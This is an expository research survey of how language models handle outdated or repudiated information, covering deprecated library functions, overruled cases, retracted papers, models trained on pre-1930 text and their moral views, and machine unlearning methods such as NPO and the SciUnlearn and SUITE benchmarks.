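In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models the information directly. They collected 270 changes made to Python libraries after December 2023: 45 deprecated or removed functions, 128 modified functions and 97 new ones. They chose 11 models whose training data ended earlier, so that the models would mostly know the old versions, and asked them for working examples of the new code.

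| Information in the prompt | Answers that tried to follow the change | Share of those that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the change | 74.6% | 42.6% |
| Description and full documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% |

Multiplying the two columns suggests that about 32% of answers both followed the change and ran when the models were given only the description, and about 62% did when they were given the documentation. Asking the models to reason and then check their own code raised the share of answers that ran from 66.4% to about 74%.

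Modified functions were the hardest. With full documentation, 87.1% of answers attempted the change and 58.2% of those ran. Ashik and colleagues think small changes conflict most with what a model has memorised, because nearly everything about the function still looks familiar. For one model, CodeLlama-13B, the share of attempts at modified functions that ran fell from 41.9% to 14.3% when it received the documentation.

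Memory was only part of the problem. Even with the best prompts, 195 answers ignored the change completely, but only 16.4% of those simply used the old function. Among answers that attempted the change but failed to run, the most common identified cause was wrong parameters. The models were mostly small ones from 2023, and many of the errors probably came from their general weakness at coding.

A correct notice in the prompt may therefore not be enough for every task. The larger models in Gracia's test almost always chose correctly between an original and a labelled correction, but they only had to pick a passage. A model writing a program has to apply the correction in every relevant line.

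### Why a date doesn't show a document's status

An older text can remain valid after a newer one has been repudiated. *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), which established that US courts can strike down laws that violate the Constitution, still stands. *National League of Cities v. Usery* (1976), which overruled *Maryland v. Wirtz*, was itself overruled nine years later. In science, James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA is still valid, while a 2020 *Nature Communications* paper on mentorship has been retracted.

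A model that always gave newer documents more weight would favor the mentorship paper. Discounting documents for their age would work even worse in law. By Pew's count, the Supreme Court has overturned fewer than 1% of its rulings, so most of the old rulings a model discounted would never have been overturned.

A text's date shows what its author could have known. An article written in 2005 couldn't have mentioned the Wakefield paper's full retraction in 2010, but one written in 2015 could have. To use these dates, a model also needs to know when the retraction happened.

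Version numbers are more informative than dates because maintainers publish what each version contains. A version number still isn't enough by itself, because maintainers don't always follow the common convention that small version changes shouldn't break existing code, as Cipollone and colleagues note. They therefore recorded every change in a table with a row for each function and a column for each version, entering 1 where the function exists and 0 where it doesn't. They filled it in by comparing the official documentation with the installed software, and left 3.4% of the cells undecided.

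### A fuller status record

The repudiation labels described earlier record an item's status, scope, notice and successor. If they also included when the item was in force, a developer could work out its status for any date or version. Here are the fuller entries for *Plessy* and for `torch.lstsq`, a PyTorch function that fits a line or surface to data.

| Field | *Plessy*, public schools | *Plessy*, city buses | `torch.lstsq` |
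|---|---|---|---|
| Date written | 18 May 1896 | 18 May 1896 | August 2019 (version 1.2) |
| Period in force | 1896–1954 | 1896–1956 | Versions 1.2 to 1.8 |
| Date repudiated | 17 May 1954 | 13 November 1956 | June 2021 (version 1.9) |
| Scope | Segregation in public education | Segregation on city buses | The whole function |
| Authority | US Supreme Court, in *Brown* | US Supreme Court, in *Gayle v. Browder* | PyTorch's maintainers |
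| Successor | Separate schools are inherently unequal | States can't segregate city buses | `torch.linalg.lstsq` |

*Plessy* needs more than one entry because the Court rejected its doctrine in one area of life after another. In *Gayle v. Browder*, the Court upheld a lower court's ruling against bus segregation in Montgomery, Alabama. Its order was a few lines long and didn't mention *Plessy*, so a search for the name would miss it, and somebody who knows the law has to make the connection.

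"In force" also needs a definition, because `torch.lstsq` and `DataFrame.append` both kept working for a time after their maintainers advised against using them. A function's record should therefore give both its deprecation date and its removal date.

Successors can be repudiated too. PyTorch's maintainers deprecated `torch.gels` in version 1.2 in favor of `torch.lstsq`, which they later deprecated as well. A record for `torch.gels` that lists only its immediate successor would send programmers to another deprecated function, so software should follow the chain to the end. Programmers may also need more than the new name, because `torch.linalg.lstsq` takes its two main inputs in the opposite order from `torch.lstsq`.

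### When something held and when it was recorded

A single set of dates can't show what people believed before a repudiation. Database designers solve this with *bitemporal* databases, which store two periods for each fact. The *valid time* is when the fact held in the world, and the *transaction time* is when the database contained that entry. When a fact changes, the database closes the old entry but keeps it, and adds a new one.

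The table applies this to *Plessy* in public schools and to the invented paper on a food supplement, which a journal published in 2016 and retracted in 2019. It assumes that somebody updated the database immediately each time.

| Item | Valid time | Entry added | Entry closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Plessy*, public schools | From 1896, no end | 1896 | 1954 |
| *Plessy*, public schools | 1896–1954 | 1954 | Still open |
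| Supplement paper | From 2016, no end | 2016 | 2019 |
| Supplement paper | Never | 2019 | Still open |

The overruling in *Brown* gave the old rule's valid time an end date, while the retraction left the supplement paper with no valid time at all. In practice, the legal end date is less exact, because courts often apply a new rule to pending cases.

With both kinds of date, a model can use the currently open entry to answer that there was no good evidence in 2017 that the supplement works. It can also use the entry that was open in 2017 to answer that a careful doctor could reasonably have trusted the paper that year. If the database kept only the latest status, that doctor would look negligent.

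An editor would record the 1985 reversal by closing the entry that listed *Wirtz* as overruled and opening a new one. A developer could then see that an "overruled" label from 1980 had been correct at the time, and find which training documents still had that label.

Records can also lag behind the facts they describe. Cipollone and colleagues found that `torch.Size` had been part of PyTorch since its earliest releases, but the official documentation didn't list it until version 2.4, in July 2024. Anyone who dated `torch.Size` from the documentation would be wrong by years.

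Training on these records could be fairly simple. Cipollone and colleagues automatically generated nearly 95,000 test questions from their tables of functions and versions. A developer could use the same method to write training examples, such as "Which function should I use in PyTorch 1.5?" and the same question for PyTorch 2.3, or "Could a state segregate its schools in 1920?" and the same question for 1960. The questions in each pair differ only in the date or version, so the model can only get both right by learning what changed and when.

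## Abandoned moral views and models trained on old text

Most fields in a status record for an abandoned moral view have no agreed answer, whereas a record for `torch.lstsq` is easy to fill in because PyTorch's maintainers publish what they deprecate and when.

Sweden banned parents from hitting their children in 1979, but the practice is still legal at home throughout the United States, where many parents defend it, some for religious reasons. Labeling the view that parents should hit children who misbehave as "repudiated, 1979" would be correct only for Sweden.

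The moral question of slavery is far more settled, but even slavery was abolished at different times in different countries. Britain passed an abolition act for most of its colonies in 1833, while Brazil didn't abolish slavery until 1888.

### Describing, voicing and acting on a view

In 1936 Gallup asked Americans whether they approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) reuses the question in studying how people today respond to a model trained on old text. A modern model might need the view behind that question for some tasks but should ignore it in others.

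| Use of the view | Example request | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Describing it | Why did people object to married women working? | The arguments people made, and who made them |
| Voicing it | Write a speech for an employer in a play set in 1936 | A convincing speech, in character |
| Acting on it | Rank these job applicants | A ranking that ignores whether they are married |

Writing a speech for a character who holds an abandoned moral view is the awkward case, because somebody can copy the speech out of the play and post it as a sincere argument. But a model that can't write the speech is less useful to a playwright or a history teacher, and perhaps to someone who wants to practise answering it.

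The most serious failure is for a model to act on the view. This could happen even when nobody mentions the view, as it did with the false claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted in their models. A developer therefore needs to test the model's rankings as well as ask it what it thinks of working wives. The models in that study could also learn to pretend that a claim was true without believing it, which gives some reason to hope that a model can voice a view without acting on it, although those claims were about facts rather than morals.

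### Three models with no later text to correct them

An ordinary corpus contains old moral views alongside later criticism of them, so it is hard to tell what a model learns from the old text alone. Researchers have trained several models from scratch on text written before a cutoff date, mainly to study history and forecasting. The table compares three of them.

| | talkie | Ranke-4B | TypewriterLM |
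|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 13 billion | 4 billion | 7.24 billion |
| Tokens of text | 260 billion | 80 billion | 54 billion |
| Cutoff | End of 1930 | Several, from 1913 to 1946 | 1913 |

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest of these models in *Introducing talkie*. They trained it on English-language books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions, and chose 1930 as the cutoff because works up to then are out of copyright in the United States. To make it conversational, they fine-tuned it on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias.

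Ranke-4B is a family of models named after the historian Leopold von Ranke. Its makers include Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, who explain its purpose in *History LLMs*. A historian who studies the 1938 Munich Agreement can't forget the war that followed, and a model trained on modern text has the same hindsight. A model trained only on text from before the war doesn't.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM, taking 97.7% of its tokens from books in Harvard Library's collections. They were stricter about fine-tuning, where every word in a training answer had to come from a passage written before the cutoff, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". They worried that answers written freely by a modern model would introduce modern language and perspectives.

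#### Later text still leaks in

Old collections contain misdated documents, and old books can have modern introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus for anachronistic phrases, but an earlier, smaller version of talkie could still describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws he signed. The 13-billion-parameter version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

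Part of the problem for TypewriterLM was that libraries may catalogue a journal under the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s or later can pass a 1913 filter. Output from an early version of the model stated that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had abolished segregation. Luo and colleagues traced this to the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789. Such a leak matters a lot for moral questions because it gives the model the later correction it was supposed to lack.

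Luo and colleagues also asked the models about 1,744 historical events. The conversational version of talkie showed some knowledge of 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. The better version of TypewriterLM showed some knowledge of 20.3% and 0.6%. The leaks therefore look small, but TypewriterLM recalled so few of the events before its cutoff that it may also have absorbed later text it can't recall.

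Leaked values are harder to find than leaked events. A wrong date is obvious, but if a 1913 model gives a fairly liberal answer about women's work, the answer could come from a modern document or from one of the many people who held liberal views in 1913. A liberal answer from talkie could also come from its training with Anthropic's Claude models, which Levine and colleagues used to rate its answers and hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this gave it some modern habits, and one version wrote in listicles after the training.

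### The moral views these models express

Developers of models trained on old text mostly describe the abandoned moral views in general terms. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the values of its texts and can offend people. Göttlich and colleagues report that models with early cutoffs reproduce the "normative judgments" of their period more reliably. Luo and colleagues say that their model reflects "one possible 1913 worldview".

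Yakura and colleagues took 12 moral questions from old opinion surveys and turned each into an unfinished sentence, such as "Marriage between a man and woman of different races is". They collected 25 completions per sentence from each model, plus the single most likely one, and selected a representative verdict and reason. The verdicts from talkie and GPT-5.5 were opposite on 10 of the 12 questions. Talkie's completions described interracial marriage as "unsuccessful", because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage", and the death penalty for murder as justifiable. Its completions on euthanasia and hitting children included both approval and disapproval.

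The gap is probably narrower than ten out of 12 suggests. The researchers chose contested questions, partly by looking for those on which public opinion had moved furthest. GPT-5.5 also avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 early attempts, so the researchers limited it to two verdicts.

They then compared talkie's verdicts with the oldest available polls. The majority view matched talkie's on five of eight questions. This is a weak check, because the polls all date from 1931 or later and the one on abortion is from 1962.

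People who chatted with talkie in the same study noticed that it endorsed equality in the abstract but made judgements about particular groups that contradicted that principle. Asking a model whether all people are equal is therefore a poor test of whether it has learned an old prejudice.

#### How often prejudice appears unprompted

Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained three small models on 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. Given the prompt "The Jewish question in Galicia", the middle-sized model produced an antisemitic stereotype of the period, the Jewish tavern-keeper who encourages drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The largest model wrote what looked like demographic analysis, with invented numbers that contradicted each other.

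Kocur also gave the largest model 2,577 prompts from documents that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. About 12% of its continuations (320) mentioned one. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three prejudiced. If the rest were similar, roughly 1% of all the continuations would be prejudiced, but three cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

Old text can teach a model, at least a small one that only continues text, to produce fluent prejudice when someone raises the topic, though the model does so much less often otherwise. Such prejudice has more opportunities to affect the output of a chatbot that gives advice.

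None of this shows how far later criticism corrects abandoned moral views in an ordinary model. GPT-5.5 is much larger than talkie and was fine-tuned very differently, so the later text in its corpus is only one possible reason for its different answers. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. Yakura and colleagues suggest using it as a closer comparison, and a good first test would use the same 12 sentences.

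### Surviving text and past populations

Critics object that these models can't show what people in the past believed. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* argues that the models reflect surviving archives, which depend on who could write, which genres they used and what libraries preserved. It distinguishes claims about texts, about public discourse and about whole populations, each of which needs different evidence. talkie's sentence about interracial marriage is evidence about the texts in its corpus, but showing what most Americans believed in 1930 would require other sources.

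The bias is easy to see in talkie's answers about itself. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* describes a historian's tests of the model before its release. When the historian asked 70 times for its profession, age and home, the answers usually described a man, surprisingly often in London, with an occupation such as physician, journalist or "gentleman". When asked 100 times what year it was, the model gave a median answer of about 1860. Although the model's cutoff is 1930, its moral views may come from any decade before that.

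Much of the text also comes from a few institutions. Harvard is the dominant source of TypewriterLM's text, and one digitising institution supplied about four fifths of Kocur's corpus.

Poor scanning can make the gaps worse. *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (2026) reports that Black newspapers are under-represented in the benchmarks for software that turns scanned pages into text, so developers may miss errors that mostly affect those newspapers. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on uncorrected scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. If Black newspapers scan worse than others, a model would learn less from them even when the corpus includes them.

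The people harmed by a repudiated view were often the least able to publish their objections, so a model that matches the proportions of opinion in an archive will overstate how widely people accepted the view. The same applies to the old books in an ordinary corpus, so a developer shouldn't use the balance of opinion in them to decide what "everyone" once thought.

### Old bird names and the rest of the century

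A model can also learn to imitate an era from text that expresses no moral view. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples, going through the set three times. In each example, the user asked for a bird species and the assistant gave a name that people used in the 19th century but don't use today.

The model then answered unrelated questions as if they had been asked in the 19th century. It said the US has 38 states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model to use the German names of cities that were once in Germany and are now in Poland or Czechia. It began to behave as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. The researchers repeated some of their experiments on open models, so the effect isn't limited to GPT-4.1.

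Their explanation compares two things the model might have learned from the training data $D$. One is to behave as if it were the 19th century in general ($H_{\text{era}}$), and the other is to do so only when the question is about birds ($H_{\text{birds}}$). By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(H_{\text{era}} \mid D)}{P(H_{\text{birds}} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_{\text{era}})}{P(D \mid H_{\text{birds}})} \times \frac{P(H_{\text{era}})}{P(H_{\text{birds}})}$$

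Both possibilities predict the old bird names equally well, so the first fraction on the right is about 1. The result then depends on the last fraction, which compares how plausible the two possibilities were before fine-tuning. GPT-4.1's pretraining data probably included many 19th-century speakers and nobody who was Victorian only about birds, so the general version was much more plausible beforehand. Betley and colleagues offer this as a tentative explanation after the fact, and they can't predict which other datasets will have similar effects.

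#### Facts, style and values as a bundle

A model trained on old text may learn the era's values along with its facts and style. For example, a developer might fine-tune a model on old court opinions to improve its legal prose, and find that it has also become more willing to accept the judges' assumptions about women. Filtering out morally objectionable passages wouldn't help much, because harmless details that remain, such as old bird names or formal phrasing, could still lead the model to adopt the era's values.

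Ordinary word associations can also reflect values. *TimeCapsule* (2026), which describes a model trained on 19th-century text, compared 50 terms connected with civilisation and empire. In the historical model, "progress" was close to "conquest", "empire" and "missionary", while in a modern model it was close to "improvement" and "invention". Deleting every sentence that openly defends empire could still leave many of those associations in place.

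But a model can pick up some traits of an era without the others. The two clearest effects of training on the bird names were on facts, and a model that gets the number of states wrong hasn't necessarily adopted Victorian views about race. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a model could state the current year correctly while using verbs that implied a different year. Ordinary pretraining also differs from 208 examples that all point to the same century, because it includes modern text on the same subjects, and dates can help a model keep the periods separate.

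If models do learn each era as a bundle, an era will also be harder to remove. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) makes this point about the opposite problem, getting a modern model to forget the present, which requires erasing "a whole social context" rather than a single fact.

### Who decides that a view is repudiated

If a developer labels, filters or rewrites abandoned moral views, someone has to decide which views count as abandoned. People who worry about this decision tend to fear one of two outcomes.

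Some fear that models will revive views that societies have rejected as wrong. Open corpora lean towards old books, so leaving old views unlabelled isn't neutral, and the harm falls on the groups that the views were about. A library can catalogue a racist pamphlet with some context, but a chatbot might repeat the same claim to a teenager as advice. Kocur, who released the Polish models for research, draws a similar distinction. He argues that removing their prejudice would make them less valuable to historians, but he recommends against building public chatbots on them without filters and visible framing.

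Others fear that developers will lock in current opinion. A few companies would decide which moral questions are settled for users in many countries, including religious and political minorities who never agreed. Historians would also lose material, since *TimeCapsule* argues that safety training can hide the prejudices that scholars need to study. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for how well models represent the past, describes historical models as extending cultural pluralism into the past.

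Yakura and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5, and their results are somewhat reassuring about the first fear. Those who talked to talkie lowered their rating of how much people 100 years ago valued being kind and honest, from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. They were no more likely than the others to say they had reconsidered their own values. However, they knew that the model had learned from old text, and the researchers questioned them within minutes. The result therefore provides little evidence about a modern assistant that presents an old view as its own.

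The wide disagreement among automated judges supports the second fear. Kocur gave five recent language models the same 301 passages and the same written definition of prejudice. The share of passages labeled prejudiced ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%, depending on the model. Rewording the definition changed no model's rate by more than 1.7 percentage points. A developer who picked one of these models to label a corpus would therefore be making a large moral choice, possibly without noticing.

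#### A test case: votes for women

In 1867 John Stuart Mill asked the House of Commons to give women the vote on the same terms as men. The House rejected the proposal by 196 votes to 73. Some women gained the vote in 1918, and women gained it on equal terms in 1928.

A developer in 1867 who trained a model to follow settled opinion would label women's suffrage as a rejected view, or filter it out, and the model would tell its users that women shouldn't vote. The model might also never learn the arguments that eventually changed people's minds. A policy of labeling no moral view as accepted or rejected would work better in 1867, since the model could present Mill's case for suffrage beside the majority's case against it. But the same policy would work badly today, because the model would treat women's right to vote as an open question, with the balance between the sides depending on how many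 old speeches were in the corpus.

Filtering for offensive language doesn't solve the problem either. Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*, used language models to classify 6,531 parliamentary speeches from 1803 to 2005. They found sexist content in 54% of the speeches against women's representation and 21% of those in favour. The supporters' sexism was mostly "benevolent", such as flattering stereotypes. Because models assigned these labels, the exact percentages may be off.

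Suppose a corpus has 100 speeches on each side and a filter deletes every sexist one, leaving 46 against and 79 in favour. The share in favour rises from 50% to 63%, so a student who asks how divided Parliament was gets a misleading answer. The 46 remaining speeches against are politely worded but still argue that women shouldn't take part in politics. The filter also deletes a fifth of the speeches in favour of the reform, and the earlier audits likewise found that filters remove a lot that people would want to keep.

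A better label would record who accepted or rejected the view, where and when, and who still holds it. For Mill's proposal, an 1867 label could have read "rejected by the House of Commons, 196 to 73; supported by Mill and other campaigners". That label would still be accurate now, with later reforms added below it, whereas "rejected" alone would have misled readers for most of the time since. The fuller label would also help the model describe the view or voice it in a play, without the developer having to decide whether the view is right.

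Acting is different, because a model that ranks job applicants either counts marriage against women or doesn't. Someone has to decide which, and the law where the user lives is a reasonable starting point, since it is public and people can change it. But it can't be the only standard, because a model that followed only British law in 1867 would have helped keep women off the electoral register. Dissenting arguments are most worth preserving when the law and most respectable opinion are both wrong, as they were then.

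## Unlearning repudiated claims after training

Filtering, labelling, rewriting and masking all change what a model learns during training, but many repudiations come later. A model that finished training in May 2026 learned *Humphrey's Executor* as good law, but the Supreme Court overruled that decision in June. Journals retracted about 130 a month of the biomedical papers that Mohasel Arjomandi followed.

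Developers can delete the repudiated documents and train again, but few could afford to do that every month. *Machine unlearning* instead changes the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never learned the chosen data. This can take very little compute. In *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made a seven-billion-parameter model unlearn two invented authors in eight minutes on one GPU.

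Much of this research began with privacy. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand that a company delete their personal data, and researchers looked for ways to delete it from trained models too. Someone who makes that demand wants the data removed from the model completely, whereas a journal that retracts a paper wants people to stop relying on it.

### How unlearning works

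The developer prepares a *forget set* of examples to erase and a *retain set* of examples to preserve. Paul and colleagues write the standard objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\in F}\big[\log p_\theta(a \mid q)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\in R}\big[-\log p_\theta(a \mid q)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the forget set, $R$ is the retain set, $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the retain set. The second term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, so reducing it keeps the retained answers likely. The first term is the same loss with its sign reversed, so reducing it makes the forget-set answers less likely.

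For the invented paper on a food supplement, the forget set might contain the question "Does the supplement improve memory?" with the answer "Yes". If the model's probability for "Yes" falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the first term falls from about −0.22 to −2.30.

Using the first term alone is called *gradient ascent*, and it tends to wreck the model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that general performance quickly dropped to zero and the model began writing gibberish. This happens because $\log p$ has no lower limit. Cutting the probability from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the term by as much as cutting it from 1 to 0.1, so training keeps lowering the probability long after the model has effectively stopped giving the answer.

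*Gradient difference* adds the retain set. At each step, the algorithm works out which change to the parameters would most increase the loss on each set. It moves towards that change for the forget set and away from it for the retain set:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, w_f \nabla_\theta L_{\text{forget}} - \eta\, w_r \nabla_\theta L_{\text{retain}}$$

The step size is $\eta$, and the weights $w_f$ and $w_r$ balance forgetting against retention. Training on the retain set repairs some of the damage, but the forgetting term does not weaken as training continues.

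*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) makes it fade. It adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO) by keeping only the worse answer from each pair. The loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\in F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(a \mid q)}{p_0(a \mid q)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $p_0$ is the probability under the original model and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer chooses. As the answer becomes less likely, this loss approaches zero instead of falling forever. Each update is the gradient ascent update multiplied by a weight:

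$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta} + p_0^{\beta}}$$

The table shows the weight for an answer that began with a probability of 0.8, taking $\beta = 1$.

| Current probability of the answer | Weight in gradient ascent | Weight in NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.08 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.008 | 1 | 0.02 |

A smaller $\beta$ weakens this brake, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Developers usually also add the retain-set loss to NPO.

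Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors. They started with a Llama 2 model that had learned about all of them and tried to remove 10%. Since the authors are invented, the researchers could train a model that had never seen that 10% and use it as the standard. NPO with a retain set was the only method that came close to this standard while keeping most of the model's other abilities. When asked about a forgotten author, the resulting model gave fluent answers with the wrong details. A model that had never heard of the author might do the same, but this would be a bad way to answer a question about a drug.

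### Forgetting retracted claims

Paul and colleagues built the SciUnlearn benchmark to test whether unlearning removes a scientific claim or only the answers to particular questions about it. They took papers from Dolma, an open corpus used to train the OLMo models. One part covers 141 claims from 91 papers that journals later retracted. The other two parts cover 170 claims from computer science and 127 from medicine.

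GPT-5 extracted the claims and wrote eight questions about each. Two were multiple choice, two were true or false, two were fill-in-the-blank, and two gave an assertion and a reason and asked whether the reason explained the assertion. The researchers discarded questions that failed a check and split the rest into two sets. They trained a model to forget the answers in one set, then tested it on both. If the training removed the claim itself, scores on both sets should fall.

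They also built two retain sets. One contains claims from papers that the original papers cite, and the other contains details from the original papers that aren't part of their claims.

The table gives the results for the retracted papers, as percentages of answers that matched exactly. NPO here includes the retain-set loss. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model and training | Question set 1 | Question set 2 | Claims in cited papers | MMLU |
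|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, before unlearning | 87.9 | 84.6 | 87.3 | 58.8 |
| Gradient difference on set 1 | 44.6 | 78.5 | 86.3 | 58.9 |
| Gradient difference on set 2 | 54.9 | 44.1 | 68.3 | 56.0 |
| NPO on set 1 | 62.8 | 75.1 | 68.8 | 55.2 |
| NPO on set 2 | 85.6 | 83.1 | 87.2 | 58.4 |
| Llama, before unlearning | 84.6 | 76.2 | 83.7 | 64.8 |
| Gradient difference on set 1 | 67.9 | 75.4 | 85.0 | 64.7 |
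| Gradient difference on set 2 | 80.3 | 59.2 | 87.0 | 63.4 |
| NPO on set 1 | 33.1 | 12.8 | 66.2 | 51.1 |
| NPO on set 2 | 44.4 | 1.8 | 80.8 | 56.4 |

Gradient difference on set 1 roughly halved OLMo's score on the questions it trained on, from 87.9% to 44.6%. On the other questions about the same claims, the score fell only from 84.6% to 78.5%. The model's average loss also rose more on the trained questions (by 3.53) than on the others (by 0.15).

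Training OLMo on set 2 gave a less clear result, because the score on set 1 also fell a lot, to 54.9%. This drop may not reflect deeper forgetting. The score on claims in the cited papers, which the model was supposed to keep, also fell by 19 points. On set 1, a looser measure that gives credit for partly matching answers fell only from 94.7% to 82.5%, and the loss rose by only 0.33.

#### Why wider forgetting did more damage

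NPO affected Llama's answers to both sets of questions, but training on set 1 cut the model's MMLU score from 64.8% to 51.1%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

A likely explanation is that a model doesn't store a claim separately from the rest of what it learned. To answer a question about the supplement, it also uses what it learned about memory, clinical trials and the format of the question. A small change to the parameters can make it fail one question, but making it fail every question about the claim takes larger changes to parameters it also uses elsewhere.

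The retain set mainly protects the knowledge it contains. After NPO training on set 2, Llama still answered 96.3% of questions about other details in the retracted papers, but its MMLU score fell by more than eight points. A developer who checked only the retained questions could miss much of the damage. The settings may also have contributed to the damage. Paul and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.3, at which NPO still pushes an answer's probability down with 40% of its original strength after the answer has become a hundred times less likely.

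#### Scores that are too low

A score of 1.8% is lower than somebody who had never heard of the claims would get, since they would still answer some true-or-false questions correctly by guessing. A model that almost never gives the correct answer is either avoiding it or no longer producing usable answers, so such a low score doesn't show nearly perfect forgetting.

Examples from the computer science part show how avoidance can happen. When asked whether certain true statements were true or false, models trained with each of five methods answered "False". If a question has only two possible answers, lowering the probability of one raises that of the other, so the model learns to deny the claim. When the claim comes from a retracted paper, the denial may be just as unsupported.

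True-or-false questions were also the easiest to disrupt. After unlearning with gradient difference on the computer science claims, OLMo got 67% of the trained true-or-false questions wrong but only 15% of the multiple-choice ones. An evaluation that relied on true-or-false questions would make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

#### Famous papers were harder to forget

For some computer science papers, training on one set of questions also caused errors on the other. These papers usually had fewer citations than papers where the errors were limited to the trained questions. Paul and colleagues suggest that a highly cited paper's claims are harder to remove because more later papers in the corpus discuss it. If so, unlearning, like filtering, works best on obscure papers.

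*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) seems to find the opposite. Models forgot a fact more effectively when they had learned it from several paraphrases than from one description. But the experiment used controlled fine-tuning data, and facts were harder to unlearn when they shared a chunk of text with other facts. In a real corpus, a famous finding is paraphrased many times and often shares passages with other facts, so the difficulty added by shared passages could easily outweigh the benefit of paraphrases.

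SciUnlearn has only 91 retracted papers, and the researchers tested two models with seven or eight billion parameters. They also didn't test methods that edit a model's internal representations directly.

### Better questions for forgetting

Part of the failure may come from the training questions. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SUITE, a dataset for unlearning real events, such as the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. A reverse question gives the number of seconds and asks for the shuttle. An indirect question, used only in the test, asks about "the disaster of January 1986" without naming the shuttle.

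Each question had 15 versions, and a fact counted as forgotten only if none of them got the model to reveal it. The retain set included nearby facts, such as the Challenger's first flight, and unrelated questions that shared a word, such as one about the depth of the Challenger Deep in the Pacific.

After unlearning with NPO on an older dataset, a small Llama model answered only 16% of the direct questions but 92% of the reverse ones. After training on SUITE instead, it revealed only 12% of the facts under any kind of question. Gradient difference improved from 16% to 4%, and its score on the retain questions rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, compared with 51.1% for the original model. Nearly every method benefited from SUITE, so a developer who wants to remove a retracted claim should probably spend as much effort on the training questions as on the algorithm.

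The wide retain set matters because models can forget far too much. After training on the older dataset, most of the models couldn't identify the first letter that appears twice in "Challenger".

An unlearning method also has to address what the model says in place of the forgotten answer. Models trained only to suppress an answer often produced gibberish or harmful fabrications, including a false scandal about a real singer. Peleg and colleagues designed JensUn++ to make the model refuse instead. After unlearning the Challenger facts with this method, the model revealed none of them and scored 50.5% on the retain questions, almost the same as the original model. But these facts concerned one event, which is much easier to separate from other knowledge than a legal doctrine that appears throughout decades of cases.

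### When only part of the bad data is known

A developer who wants to remove a retracted paper's claim from a model often doesn't know exactly what to delete, because many other documents in the corpus repeat the claim. Privacy research usually assumes that the developer has a complete list. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) addresses a much closer problem, in which the developer has found a sample of the wrong training data and wants to remove the effect of all of it.

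They measure how much the developer has found with

$$\alpha = \frac{|S_f|}{|S_m|}$$

where $S_m$ is all the bad data and $S_f$ is the part identified. When $\alpha = 1$, retraining without $S_f$ is the best possible result, and other methods try to imitate it cheaply. When $\alpha$ is smaller, retraining no longer sets the standard, because the new model learns from the bad data that nobody found.

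In the supplement example, suppose the developer finds the original paper and its two preprints, but not the news reports or the papers that cite it. Retraining would remove 30 of the 100 supporting passages, but the model would learn from the other 70 again. An unlearning method that perfectly imitated retraining would have the same flaw.

Goel and colleagues showed this with image classifiers. In one test, they added a small white patch to 1% of the training images and labelled all of those images as the same class. The trained model then put any image with the patch in that class. Retraining without the altered images they had identified didn't help until they had found at least 80% of the altered images.

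One method, selective synaptic dampening, worked even when the researchers had identified only 10% of the bad examples. It finds the parameters that matter much more for those examples than for the rest of the data, and shrinks them. But it lowered overall accuracy by about nine points on one dataset, and it failed completely in a second test, where the researchers had swapped the labels of half the images in two classes, such as cats and dogs. The model's response to the patch in the first test seemed to depend heavily on a few parameters, whereas the swapped labels affected many parameters a little.

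#### Patterns and isolated errors

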